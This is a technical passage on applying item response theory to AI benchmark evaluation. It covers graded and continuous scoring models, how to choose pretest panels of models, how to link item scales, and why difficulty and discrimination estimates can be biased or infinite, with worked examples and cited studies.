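Reversed thresholds are a good reason to read some of the answers. The criteria for partial credit may be so narrow that graders rarely give it, or the question may depend on a single insight. With a small panel, the reversal may also be noise, because only a few answers received the middle grade. None of these explanations is an automatic reason to drop the item.

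### Reducing thresholds to one difficulty

Evaluators often want one number per item, for instance to sort a test from easy to hard. They can use the average of the item's thresholds, which Penfield uses as the item's center, or the ability at which the expected score is half the maximum. Both are 0 for the wide item and the narrow item.

With three equally spaced scores, an item's average threshold always equals the ability at which its expected score is half the maximum, under both the graded response model and the partial credit model. With more grades, the two can differ. One of Penfield's example items has four grades, thresholds of −1.6, −0.8 and 1.5, and a discrimination of 2.5. Its average threshold is −0.3, but under the graded response model its expected score reaches half the maximum at an ability of about −0.66.

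The average is also more sensitive than the half-score ability to an extreme threshold. If the top threshold in Penfield's example were 4 instead of 1.5, the average would rise from −0.3 to about 0.5, while the half-score ability would stay at about −0.66. In AI tests, the top threshold often has the least data, so the half-score ability is usually the safer summary when few AI models have earned full marks. However, the half-score ability depends on the points assigned to each grade. If partially correct answers earned 0.5 points instead of 1, out of a maximum of 2, it would rise even though the thresholds had not changed.

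A single difficulty is enough to sort items whose thresholds have similar spacing, but not to predict how often an AI model will earn a particular grade. The wide and narrow items have the same difficulty, yet a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance of giving a complete answer to the wide item and an 86% chance for the narrow one. A single number can also hide the effect of a rubric change. If a revision made partial credit stricter and full credit more lenient, turning the wide item into the narrow one, both summaries would stay at 0. Anyone who reuses the item should therefore store all its thresholds, its discrimination and the name of the ordinal model.

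### When graded scores add precision

For an item with several grades, Fisher information is:

information = sum over all grades of (change in the chance of the grade per unit of ability)² / (chance of the grade)

With only two grades, this reduces to the 2PL formula. For the generalized partial credit model, it gives discrimination² times the variance of the score, with the grades numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

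The wide item shows what an evaluator gains by keeping all three grades instead of merging them into pass or fail:

| Ability | Three grades | Pass means at least partially correct | Pass means fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Fifty items like this one, scored with three grades, are as informative at ability 0 as 73 scored pass or fail. At ability 2, three grades are barely more informative than pass/fail scoring that requires full credit, but about four times as informative as pass/fail scoring that accepts partial credit. Grading is therefore most useful when the tested AI models vary widely in ability, or when nobody knows in advance which pass mark would suit them.

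The narrow item gains much less because graders rarely give the middle grade. At ability 0, its information rises from 0.25 with two grades to 0.27 with three.

The information from a right-or-wrong item, added up over the whole ability scale, equals the item's discrimination. Chen and colleagues give an upper limit of L − 1 times that for an item with L grades, so an item with three grades can provide up to twice as much information if its thresholds are far enough apart. With discrimination 1, the wide item has a total of about 1.6 and the narrow item about 1.1. Adding grades to a rubric can therefore produce very little extra information if models rarely receive those grades.

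*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) derives how much information about ability is lost when a test records several kinds of answer as one category. The loss depends on how differently the probabilities of those answers change with ability. Merging omissions and errors loses no information if, as ability rises, both become less common at the same rate, but it discards useful evidence if errors disappear faster. In the partial credit model, the probabilities of neighboring grades always change differently with ability, so merging them always loses some information. For an item with partial credit thresholds of −1 and +1, merging the top two grades cuts the information at ability 0 from 0.42 to 0.27.

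All these figures assume that graders apply the grades consistently. If graders often confuse partially correct answers with correct ones, the fitted discrimination will fall, and so will the information, which depends on the square of discrimination. A reliable pass-or-fail mark can then be better than four unreliable grades.

Few experiments compare the score types directly. In Pilditch's tests, early stopping saved on average 73% of planned attempts with right-or-wrong scores, 75% with ordinal scores and 95% with continuous ones. Pilditch attributes the pattern to richer scores carrying more information. But the right-or-wrong tests used different benchmarks and AI models from the others, and the ordinal analysis estimated the most common grade while the continuous analysis estimated the average. The small gap between right-or-wrong and ordinal scores is therefore weak evidence of how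 much graded scores would help on the same items.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Some scores have too many possible values for separate thresholds. Examples are the share of rubric points earned or an automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a reference. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend the Rasch model to such scores. The same curve now gives the expected score instead of the chance of passing, so difficulty is the ability at which the expected score is 0.5. Actual scores vary around the expected score according to a normal distribution with this variance:

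variance = noise × expected score × (1 − expected score)

Scores therefore vary most around 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. A noise of 1 gives the same variance as a right-or-wrong item, and a lower value makes each score more informative. Balkır and colleagues estimate one noise value for each combination of dataset and scoring method, shared by all the items in it. They define discrimination as 1 divided by the square root of the noise.

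An item's estimated difficulty is log((1 − m) / m), where m is its average score across the calibration runs. An average of 0.7 gives a difficulty of −0.85. This shortcut works only because every calibration model was run on every item.

The information of a score is approximately:

information = expected score × (1 − expected score) / noise

The exact formula has another term because the variance also changes with ability, but Balkır and colleagues leave it out. Omitting it did not change which items the system chose on eight of their nine combinations. On the ninth, where scores were noisiest, including the term made the rankings worse.

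They tested 21 AI models from six families on five datasets covering summarization, translation, question answering and detecting personal information. Each model ran at four temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. In each round they held out four models, calibrated the items on the other 17, and then ranked the held-out models using a budget equivalent to about 20 items each. They compared adaptive selection with random items and with a fixed set of the items that best separated the calibration models. The table shows how well each method reproduced the ranking from the full dataset, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

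| Test | Adaptive items | Random items | Fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine combinations | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA, scored by an AI grader on a 10-point rubric | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Three models from families left out of the calibration, average of all nine | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A tau of 0.75 means about 88% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 81% for a tau of 0.62. On average, the adaptive method did better than random selection and slightly better than the fixed subset, but the adaptive method and the fixed subset each did best on four of the nine combinations. The fixed subset was riskier with unfamiliar families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, it put the three new models in roughly the reverse order. But three models form only three pairs, so a single mistake changes tau a lot.

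The adaptive method's confident rankings of one model above another were correct 99% of the time, partly because it reported ties so often. It reported ties for 51% of pairs, while the full data showed ties for only 26%. Calibration also took 68 complete runs through each dataset, so the method saves computation overall only after about 70 later evaluations.

The variance assumption fit the data poorly. Balkır and colleagues compared predicted and observed variance at different score levels. On six of the nine combinations, the formula fit worse than assuming the same variance everywhere. The rankings were often good anyway, and the combination with the best ranking had one of the poor fits. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants a ranking, but the experiments did not test whether the difficulty estimates themselves were accurate, and the standard errors depend directly on the variance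 formula.

The discrimination estimate reflects how closely scores follow the prediction, not how far apart the models are. On TruthfulQA with a text-similarity score, discrimination was good at 2.68, but all the models' averages were within 0.7% of each other and the method reported ties for 98% of model pairs.

Rescaling can also change what difficulty means. On BioLaySumm, a set of biomedical articles to summarize in plain language, the researchers rescaled each item's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. An item with scores from 0.1 to 0.2 can then look as hard as one with scores from 0.8 to 0.9. This may be fine for ranking models, but the resulting difficulty estimates no longer reflect how good the answers were.

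### Combining fractional and pass-or-fail scores

An evaluator who distrusts the variance formula can fit a model without one. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) keep the 2PL curve for the expected score but make no assumption about the full distribution around it. They fit the curve with the usual formula for right-or-wrong data, entering a fraction such as 0.7 in place of a 0 or 1. If the curve describes the average score correctly, the errors cancel out on average whatever the variance is. Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors from the observed variation in the results.

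Takayama and Shimizu's fractional scores are the probabilities that AI models assign to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. In simulations that started with 100 AI models with right-or-wrong scores, adding 50 with fractional scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But adding a few AI models with right-or-wrong scores to a panel with precise fractional scores made the item estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. These results depend on the low variance they chose for the simulated fractions.

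Their real data, from two leaderboards for the multiple-choice test MMLU, show a bigger risk. For 22 AI models on both leaderboards, the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than the accuracy and led to lower ability estimates. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 for that question on one leaderboard and 1 on the other. Open-ended tests can have the same problem. If one team records the share of rubric points and another records a pass at 60% of the points, the same answers will produce different difficulty estimates.

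Difficulty estimates also become unstable when an item hardly separates models, because calculating them involves dividing by the item's discrimination. Of 270 high school mathematics questions in the MMLU data, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero and therefore no usable difficulty estimate. An evaluator should report such items as uninformative instead of listing them as extremely easy or hard.

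*Item Response Thresholds Models* (Tutz, 2022) provides a common framework for tests that mix score types. Each item has a difficulty function, which in the logistic version maps each possible score to the ability needed for a 50% chance of exceeding it. A right-or-wrong item needs one value, a three-grade item needs two (its graded response thresholds), and a continuous score needs a whole curve. Pass-or-fail checks, graded answers and continuous scores can then share one ability scale, as long as they measure the same ability.

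### Matching the model to the score

Penfield recommends choosing an ordinal model based on the process that produces the grades, the number of test takers and how well the model fits. With fewer than about 400 test takers, he favors models without a separate discrimination for each item. In human testing, researchers have found stable estimates with about 300 people for the partial credit model, and with 200 or fewer for the rating scale model. Reference panels of AI models are usually smaller than these samples, so the simpler option in each row below is often the sensible first choice.

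| Type of score | Suitable model | How it expresses difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Rasch, or 2PL with enough data | One difficulty |
| Ordered grades with the same meaning on every item | Ordered logistic regression or rating scale | One difficulty per item plus shared cutpoints or steps |
| Ordered grades with separate guidance for each item | Partial credit, or graded response or generalized partial credit with enough data | A set of thresholds for each item |
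| Stages that must happen in order | Sequential | The difficulty of each stage for those who reach it |
| Categories with no clear order, such as refusals and wrong answers | Nominal response | No single difficulty |
| Rubric totals or other scores between 0 and 1 | Continuous-score model, or a 2PL curve fitted to fractions | The ability at which the expected score is 0.5 |
| A mixture of these scores, excluding unordered categories | General threshold model | A difficulty function for each item |

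## Pretesting items on models of differing capability

To estimate an item's thresholds, an evaluator needs scored answers from AI models whose abilities are near those thresholds. Evaluators usually collect these answers in a pretest, a trial run of new items before they are used to measure models. The models in the pretest are called the reference panel.

### Why the panel must span the thresholds

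Suppose eight AI models, all with a known ability of 0, each answer a pass/fail item of Rasch difficulty 3 five times. Each answer has a 4.7% chance of passing, so it contributes a Fisher information of 0.047 × 0.953, or about 0.045. The 40 answers contribute about 1.8 in total, and the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total, or about 0.74 logits. There is a 14% chance that all 40 answers fail, in which case the difficulty has no finite estimate.

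If four of the eight models have ability 3 instead, each of their answers has a 50% chance of passing and contributes 0.25. The total rises to 5.9 and the standard error falls to about 0.41, with no extra answers. Matching that with only ability-0 models would take about 131 answers in total.

Eight models at ability 3 would do even better, at 0.32, but only because the example fixes the difficulty in advance. In a real pretest the evaluator doesn't know it, and a graded item has more than one threshold to find. Take an item under the graded response model with a discrimination of 1 and thresholds of 0 and 3. Treating each threshold as a separate pass-or-fail question gives these approximate standard errors, again with 40 answers:

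| Panel | Lower threshold (0) | Upper threshold (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models at ability 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Four at ability 0, four at ability 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Eight models at ability 3 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

With all eight models at ability 0, there is a 14% chance that no response gets the top grade. If the upper threshold were 5, the chance would be 76%. The lower threshold would still look well estimated, so an evaluator who checks only the item's average score might not notice that the upper threshold is uncalibrated.

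Merging an empty category with its neighbor lets the software finish, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* reports a case in which AI personas stood in for human respondents. The fit converged after the two lowest of four categories were merged, but the personas still had not produced the low range of answers. Only 6.3% and 6.5% of them gave the lowest answer to every item on the two topics, compared with 25.8% and 8.6% of people.

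### Choosing the panel

An evaluator can use results from an earlier test of the same skill to estimate roughly where candidate models stand, then pick some that are well spread out in ability. Small models are cheap to run and cover the lower thresholds. The upper thresholds are harder to cover because there may be no model strong enough to reach them. Giving the strongest model more thinking time or better tools can extend the range a little.

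The mix of developers and model families in the panel also affects difficulty estimates. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may be weak in the same subjects. If six of eight panel models come from one family, an item on a subject in which that family is weak will look hard for models in general.

Tools and prompts can change an item's difficulty too. A model with web search can look up when ZIP codes began, which makes the forged letter from 1955 much easier to spot. So it makes sense to treat a model together with its tools, prompt and settings as one test taker. If evaluators plan to use an item on agents with web search, some models on the panel should have it too. But two settings of the same model are less useful than two different models, because they share most of their weaknesses.

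A limit on answer length can distort a pretest. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit in 48.5% of its answers on one set of tasks. Those answers passed 45 percentage points less often than its complete answers. A low score like this partly reflects the length limit rather than the model's ability.

Some models also drop out of the pretest, and not at random. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) started with 37 models and kept only the 29 that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the items. Safety filters, failed runs and rate limits caused most of the gaps. The eight excluded models included a disproportionate number of reasoning models, which left the panel less balanced than planned. An evaluator should check the panel's capability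 range again after the pretest.

### Why repeated answers don't replace more models

An evaluator with only eight models could collect more answers from each one. This reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't average out each model's particular strengths and gaps. For example, a model that has learned the history of ZIP codes will detect the forged letter nearly every time, whatever its overall ability.

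Suppose the log-odds that a model passes an item differ from the Rasch prediction by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that all the models have an ability equal to the item's difficulty. The approximate standard errors of the difficulty are then:

| Panel | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models, 5 answers each | 40 | 0.50 |
| 8 models, 40 answers each | 320 | 0.38 |
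| 16 models, 5 answers each | 80 | 0.35 |
| 40 models, 1 answer each | 40 | 0.38 |

Forty models with one answer each give as precise an estimate as eight models with 40 answers each, using an eighth of the answers. With eight models, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.35 (1 divided by the square root of 8), however many times each model answers. Software that treats all 320 answers as independent will wrongly report a standard error of about 0.11.

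Repeats are still useful for showing where a model departs from the equation, although only adding more models can average out those departures. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a pass rate of 50% and the real rate is 80%. Wang and colleagues use a measure of misfit that averages about 1 when the prediction is right. With one answer, it would average about 1.4 here, which analysts would normally accept. With 40 answers, it would average about 15, which would reveal the misfit.

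### Nine models and 40 answers each

Wang and colleagues built Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which calibrates items on a small panel of models and adds new items when a tested model falls outside the panel's range. It has four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints such as a length limit, and resisting sycophancy by keeping to a correct answer when the user pushes back. Each category has its own scale, and on three of them "ability" is more a tendency than a skill. Code checks the instruction tasks and an AI grader scores the rest. All scores are pass or fail, so the results are only indirect evidence about items that allow partial credit.

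The panel consists of three Qwen models, three Gemma models, two Mistral models and one Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. They have between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues left out two other models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs to avoid tilting the panel toward one training method. They chose nine models as the smallest panel that covered four families and a wide enough range. Even with nine models, collecting 40 answers from each model to each of 500 candidate items produces 180,000 answers per category.

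The panel's range of ability depends heavily on what the items measure. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest ability of the nine models at refusing harmful requests and the lowest at answering harmless ones. On the refusal scale, its ability was 1.41 on the full set of candidates, while the other eight models were all between −0.77 and 0.26. Only one model therefore covers the upper part of that scale, although the panel looks varied by size and developer. Choosing models by general capability doesn't guarantee a good spread on a safety scale.

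After the pretest, Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. The panel's average pass rate would have been a worse filter. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth never does, there is little evidence about where the item's difficulty lies between the ninth model's ability and the others', because no model gives mixed results. The average pass rate is still 89%, which looks usable.

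They also found a way to avoid collecting all 40 answers on unpromising items. Each model first gives 14 answers, and the remaining 26 are collected only if at least one model has both passed and failed the item. In the worst case, one model passes 20% of the time and the others never pass. The rule then wrongly drops the item if that model fails all 14 times, which has a probability of 0.8^14, or about 4%. The rule would save 15% of the answers on average, ranging from 3.5% for sycophancy to 33.5% for the instruction tasks.

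Wang and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model to each category, setting the panel's average ability to 0. They also tried the 2PL, but with nine models it predicted held-out results worse than the Rasch model in all four categories.

### What happens when one model leaves the panel

To see how much the difficulties depend on individual panel members, Wang and colleagues removed each model in turn and refitted the items on the other eight. Each new fit has its own zero, so they aligned it with the original fit by matching the average ability of the eight remaining models. The shifts in difficulty below are in logits.

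| Category | Items kept | Lowest rank correlation of difficulties | Median shift in difficulty | 95th percentile of shifts | Largest shift in the removed model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | 0.992 | 0.115 | 0.438 | 0.034 |
| Answering harmless requests | 299 | 0.978 | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.030 |
| Following constrained instructions | 183 | 0.988 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.045 |
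| Resisting sycophancy | 416 | 0.988 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.082 |

The order of the items hardly changes, and neither do the models' estimated abilities, because each estimate averages over hundreds of items. Individual item difficulties are much less stable. In every category, at least one item's difficulty shifted by more than 10 logits, and the largest shift was 13.9. A shift of 10 logits changes the odds of passing by a factor of about 22,000.

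Wang and colleagues don't explain these extreme shifts, but their filter is a likely cause, because an item can qualify when only one model has mixed results on it. If removing that model leaves eight that always fail the item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, and the software stops at some large number. A stricter filter could require mixed results from at least two models. This would exclude some of the easiest and hardest items, but those have the least reliable difficulty estimates.

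The typical shifts are also larger than chance would explain. Wang and colleagues simulated answers assuming the fitted Rasch model was exactly right, then repeated the removals. The real median shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times the simulated ones. Some of the shift therefore comes from different items being hard for different models, and 40 answers per model can't remove it.

This is a fairly weak test, since any two of the reduced panels share seven models and Wang and colleagues used all nine to choose the items. It supports using the full item set to place a model, but offers less support for adaptive testing, where a badly placed item may be one of only a few dozen that a model takes.

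### Models outside the panel's range

Wang and colleagues next tested five models from families outside the panel: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, granite-4.1-8b, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. They kept the item difficulties fixed and estimated each model's ability twice, once from all the items and once from an adaptive test of at most 55 items. Of the 20 combinations of model and category, seven fell outside the panel's range.

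| Category | Average gap between the two estimates, inside the range | Average gap, outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Following constrained instructions | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The short test works much less well for models outside the panel's ability range, except on the instruction tasks, where the only such model was close to the edge. Falcon-H1R-7B was the most extreme case. On refusing harmful requests, the panel's abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05 on the retained items, while Falcon's was estimated at 3.60 with all the items and 4.91 with the adaptive test. Both estimates use the panel's item difficulties, so close agreement between them shows that a short test can replace the full one but doesn't show whether those difficulties are right for the new families.

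When a new model falls outside the range, the system searches for about 50 new items that the model passes roughly half the time. The panel also answers these items. Wang and colleagues hold the panel's abilities fixed and estimate the new items' difficulties from the panel's answers alone. They then re-estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together. They completed this procedure for six of the seven cases.

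| Model and category | All original items | Adaptive test | All original plus new items | Adaptive test plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Falcon, harmless requests | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Falcon, constrained instructions | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
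| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

The new items brought the two estimates closer together in five of the six cases, most clearly for Falcon on harmful requests, where the gap fell from 1.31 to 0.16 logits. The gap for phi-4 barely changed and was still 0.54 logits after the extension, although the reported standard errors of its two estimates were only 0.026 and 0.048. Those standard errors are far too small because they assume that the item difficulties are exactly right.

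Adding items also doesn't fill the gap in the panel. Under the Rasch model, a new item that Falcon passes half the time has a difficulty of about 3.3 on the harmful-request scale, and even the strongest panel model would pass it only about 10% of the time. With 40 answers from each of nine models, the main concern is whether the Rasch curve is correct two or more logits away from the nearest panel model, rather than sampling error. Adding a strong model to the panel would address this more directly.

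### Linking new items to an old scale

Evaluators often pretest new items months after the old ones and on different models, so they have to link the new difficulty scale to the old one. They usually do this by including anchor items, whose difficulties on the old scale are known, in the new pretest.

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 in the new calibration. Each is 0.4 higher in the new calibration, so the new scale's zero is 0.4 lower. A new item with a difficulty of 1.9 in the new calibration therefore has a difficulty of 1.5 on the old scale.

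Now suppose someone tightened the third anchor's scoring guidance between the two pretests, and its new difficulty is 2.9 instead of 1.4. The three differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.9, with a mean of 0.9. Subtracting the mean places the new item at 1.0, half a logit too low, and does the same to every other new item. The median difference is still 0.4, which gives the correct 1.5. The evaluator can then see that the changed anchor is 1.5 logits harder than expected and treat it as a new item. The median would fail if two of the three anchors had changed in the same way, so it is better to have many anchors that don't share a topic or scoring guide.

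Under the 2PL, the scale's unit can change as well as its zero point. If the same three anchors had new difficulties of −1.6, 0.4 and 2.4, they would be twice as far apart as before. The evaluator would subtract 0.4 and then divide by 2, so a new item at 1.9 would move to 0.75. The item's discrimination would double, because a unit on the old scale covers twice as much ability.

Graded anchors provide a separate difference for each threshold. This helps because a change to the partial-credit guidance may move an item's lower threshold but not the upper one. An evaluator who links only the average of each item's thresholds would see half the change and might not recognize it.

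### Fixed-parameter calibration

Instead of shifting the new scale afterwards, evaluators can hold the anchors at their old values while fitting the new items, which puts the new difficulties directly on the old scale. Specialists in educational testing call this fixed-parameter calibration. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applied it to benchmarks that grow over time.

They fit a version of the 2PL that gives each AI model several abilities to one dataset. They then group items with similar properties and pick the most typical item in each group as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its item parameters while keeping those of the existing anchors fixed, then choose anchors from the new dataset too. A new AI model only has to answer the anchors, and older models don't have to run again.

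Habba and colleagues tested this with right-or-wrong scores from 395 models on six datasets and from 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average, and the error didn't build up as they added datasets. Refitting everything from scratch each time was no more accurate and took more computation.

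The comparison with random items is less impressive. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and full results.

| Suite and anchors per dataset | Random items, plain average | Refit everything | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets, 25 anchors | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Six datasets, 100 anchors | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, 10 anchors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, 25 anchors | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
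| MMLU, 100 anchors | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On MMLU, random items did just as well with 25 or more anchors. The main advantage of fixed parameters is therefore that they keep the scale stable with a constant amount of testing. They also improve rankings when there are few anchors.

The choice of anchors mattered more. When Habba and colleagues picked the items with the highest discrimination, prediction error rose substantially because these items covered only a narrow part of the scale. Anchors need to span the range for the same reason the panel does. On the six datasets, results were unstable with 25 reference models and reliable from about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Most pretests of open-ended items use fewer than 100 models.

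Fixing the anchors can also hide changes in their difficulty, which the shift method makes easier to see. If an anchor has become easier, perhaps because its answer has leaked into training data, the fit still uses its old difficulty, and this distorts the new items' estimates. An evaluator can check for this by first fitting the anchors freely and comparing the differences between their old and new difficulties, as in the example above. Habba and colleagues measured how well the fixed-anchor method predicts scores, so their results don't show how accurate the new items' difficulties are.

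### Keeping only items that leading models fail

Some test makers screen items against strong models before any calibration. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions with closed answers, ran each candidate question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Human reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Screening out questions that are already too easy is sensible for a test meant to last, but it also affects any difficulty estimate that uses the same models or their screening answers.

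If five screening models of ability 0 each try an item of difficulty 0, each has a 50% chance of passing. The item survives the screen only if all five fail, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Out of 1,000 such items, about 31 would survive, although they are no harder than the ones the screen rejected. If each model later answers a surviving item three more times, about half of those 15 answers will pass. Including the five screening failures lowers the pass rate to 37.5% and raises the estimated difficulty from 0 to about 0.5.

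Discarding the screening answers removes this bias, but not the effect of the screening models' weaknesses on particular items. Suppose a model's log-odds of passing any item are equally likely to be 1 logit above or below the Rasch prediction. On an item that matches its ability, its pass rate is then either 73% or 27%. If it fails the item in screening, its pass rate is probably the lower one, and it has a 39% chance of passing on a second attempt. A model of the same ability outside the screening would have a 50% chance. The item therefore looks harder for the screening models than for others, which makes comparisons between the two groups unfair to the screening models.

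It is therefore better to pretest the surviving items on models that weren't used to select them. Evaluators should also keep some items that leading models pass, because items that the weaker panel models all fail can't distinguish between those models. The screen will also let through questions with wrong answer keys, since a good model will fail them. The expert review in *Humanity's Last Exam* was a partial safeguard against this.

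Sharma and colleagues calibrated the benchmark's 513 multiple-choice questions without images, again scored right or wrong. All 29 models failed the same 85 questions (17%). They removed these, which is reasonable for the calibration, but throwing them away would be wasteful because an evaluator can store them as "harder than this panel" and pretest them again when stronger models arrive.

Screening items against leading models also didn't make the test most precise for those models. On the remaining 428 items, precision peaked at an ability of −0.35 and fell substantially above 0, where the strongest models were. The difficulty estimates are also uncertain. The models answered only 17% of these questions correctly on average, about the same as guessing among six options, and the 2PL doesn't account for guessing. Each model answered each question only once, so lucky guesses can't be distinguished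 from knowledge. Open-ended versions of the questions would largely avoid this problem.

### Calibrating in two stages

Testers can also use a first pretest to discard weak items and a second to calibrate the rest more carefully. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, did this for choices in economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Their main experiments induced emotions by changing the models' internal activations, but they calibrated the items on answers given without induced emotion. The scales measure tendencies in each type of game, so an item's difficulty does not reflect how hard the game is to understand.

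Lin and colleagues' calibration is one of the few on AI models to include ordered responses. They fitted a 2PL to the two-option items and an ordered logistic model to the ordered items, separately for each of seven types of task. In the first stage, the equations fitted the full pool of candidates well. Every item had a positive discrimination, and the thresholds of the ordered items were in the right order. However, when they refitted the data with different random seeds, the estimates for at least one item in every task type moved by more than their limit. They concluded that the estimates were good enough for choosing items but that nobody should rely on the exact values.

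They then removed unstable and redundant items, checked that the rest still covered a variety of roles and scenarios, and refitted the equations. The final set had 78 items, with 10 to 12 for each task type. The lowest discrimination in any task type rose from 0.27 to 0.46, and no item's difficulty varied by more than 0.22 between seeds.

Lin and colleagues had removed the items whose difficulty estimates changed most, which by itself accounts for some of this improvement. Using different seeds also tests only whether the fitting procedure reaches the same estimates, and a different panel of models could still give different difficulties. Their respondents were repeated runs of the same models, so the data contain fewer independent test takers than the number of runs suggests. A stronger second stage would collect new answers to the retained items, with at least some models not used in the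 first stage.

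## Fitting difficulty from a small number of models

After a pretest, the evaluator has to estimate item difficulties from a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. Human testing programs often have thousands of rows. The AI pretests described so far mostly had between nine and a few hundred, with many models from the same families and often more items than models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Classical estimation methods sometimes couldn't handle the largest benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

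### Joint maximum likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood looks for the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed scores most probable. Takayama and Shimizu use a procedure of this kind, which starts from a rough guess, estimates the abilities with the items fixed, and then estimates the items with the abilities fixed. After each round it rescales the estimates to keep the same zero and unit, and it repeats until they stop changing. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so it is worth running from several starting points.

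Joint estimation needs no assumption about how abilities are distributed, but it has a bias that adding AI models doesn't remove. Suppose a test has only two Rasch items, and item B is one logit harder than item A. Among AI models that pass exactly one item, 73% pass A. The joint method places all of these models halfway between the two items, because that is where the expected total score is 1. To match the 73% pass rate, it has to place A one logit below that point and B one logit above it. The estimated gap is then two logits, twice the true gap.

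*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids joint estimation for this reason, since every new AI model adds another unknown ability. But the exaggeration shrinks as the test gets longer and is only about 2% with 50 Rasch items. Conditional maximum likelihood removes the exaggeration by comparing only AI models with the same total score. In the example, the odds of passing A instead of B are 73 to 27, which gives the correct gap of one logit. The method works for the Rasch and partial credit models but not when each item has its own unknown discrimination.

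### Marginal maximum likelihood

Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters without estimating each AI model's ability at the same time. It assumes that abilities come from a known distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each model, the software calculates the probability of its whole row of scores at many possible abilities, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to abilities near the middle of the curve. It adjusts the item parameters until the observed rows are as probable as possible, then holds them fixed while it estimates each model's ability.

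The bell curve is often a poor description of a reference panel, which might contain a cluster of small open models and a few much stronger ones. This has less effect on ability estimates when the test is long. Fifty Rasch items that match a model's ability give a standard error of about 0.28 logits, and the bell curve pulls the estimate only about 7% of the way toward the average. The assumption matters more when each model has answered only a handful of items.

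In most AI calibrations, however, the shortage is of scores per item, not scores per model. Marginal maximum likelihood doesn't solve that, and some item estimates can still be infinite.

### Why some estimates are infinite

Suppose 20 AI models of ability 0 all fail an item. The chance of this is 38% if the item's difficulty is 3, 87% if it is 5, and over 99.9% if it is 10. Raising the difficulty always improves the fit, so there is no best value. The large number that the software reports only reflects when it stopped searching.

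Discrimination has the same problem when an item separates the panel perfectly. Suppose ten models of ability −1 fail an item and ten of ability 1 pass it. If the item's difficulty is 0, the chance of this result is 0.2% with a discrimination of 1, 38% with 3 and over 99.9% with 10. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step, so the estimated discrimination goes to infinity. The data don't determine the difficulty either, because a step anywhere between −1 and 1 fits perfectly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that small panels make both problems more likely because their scores vary less.

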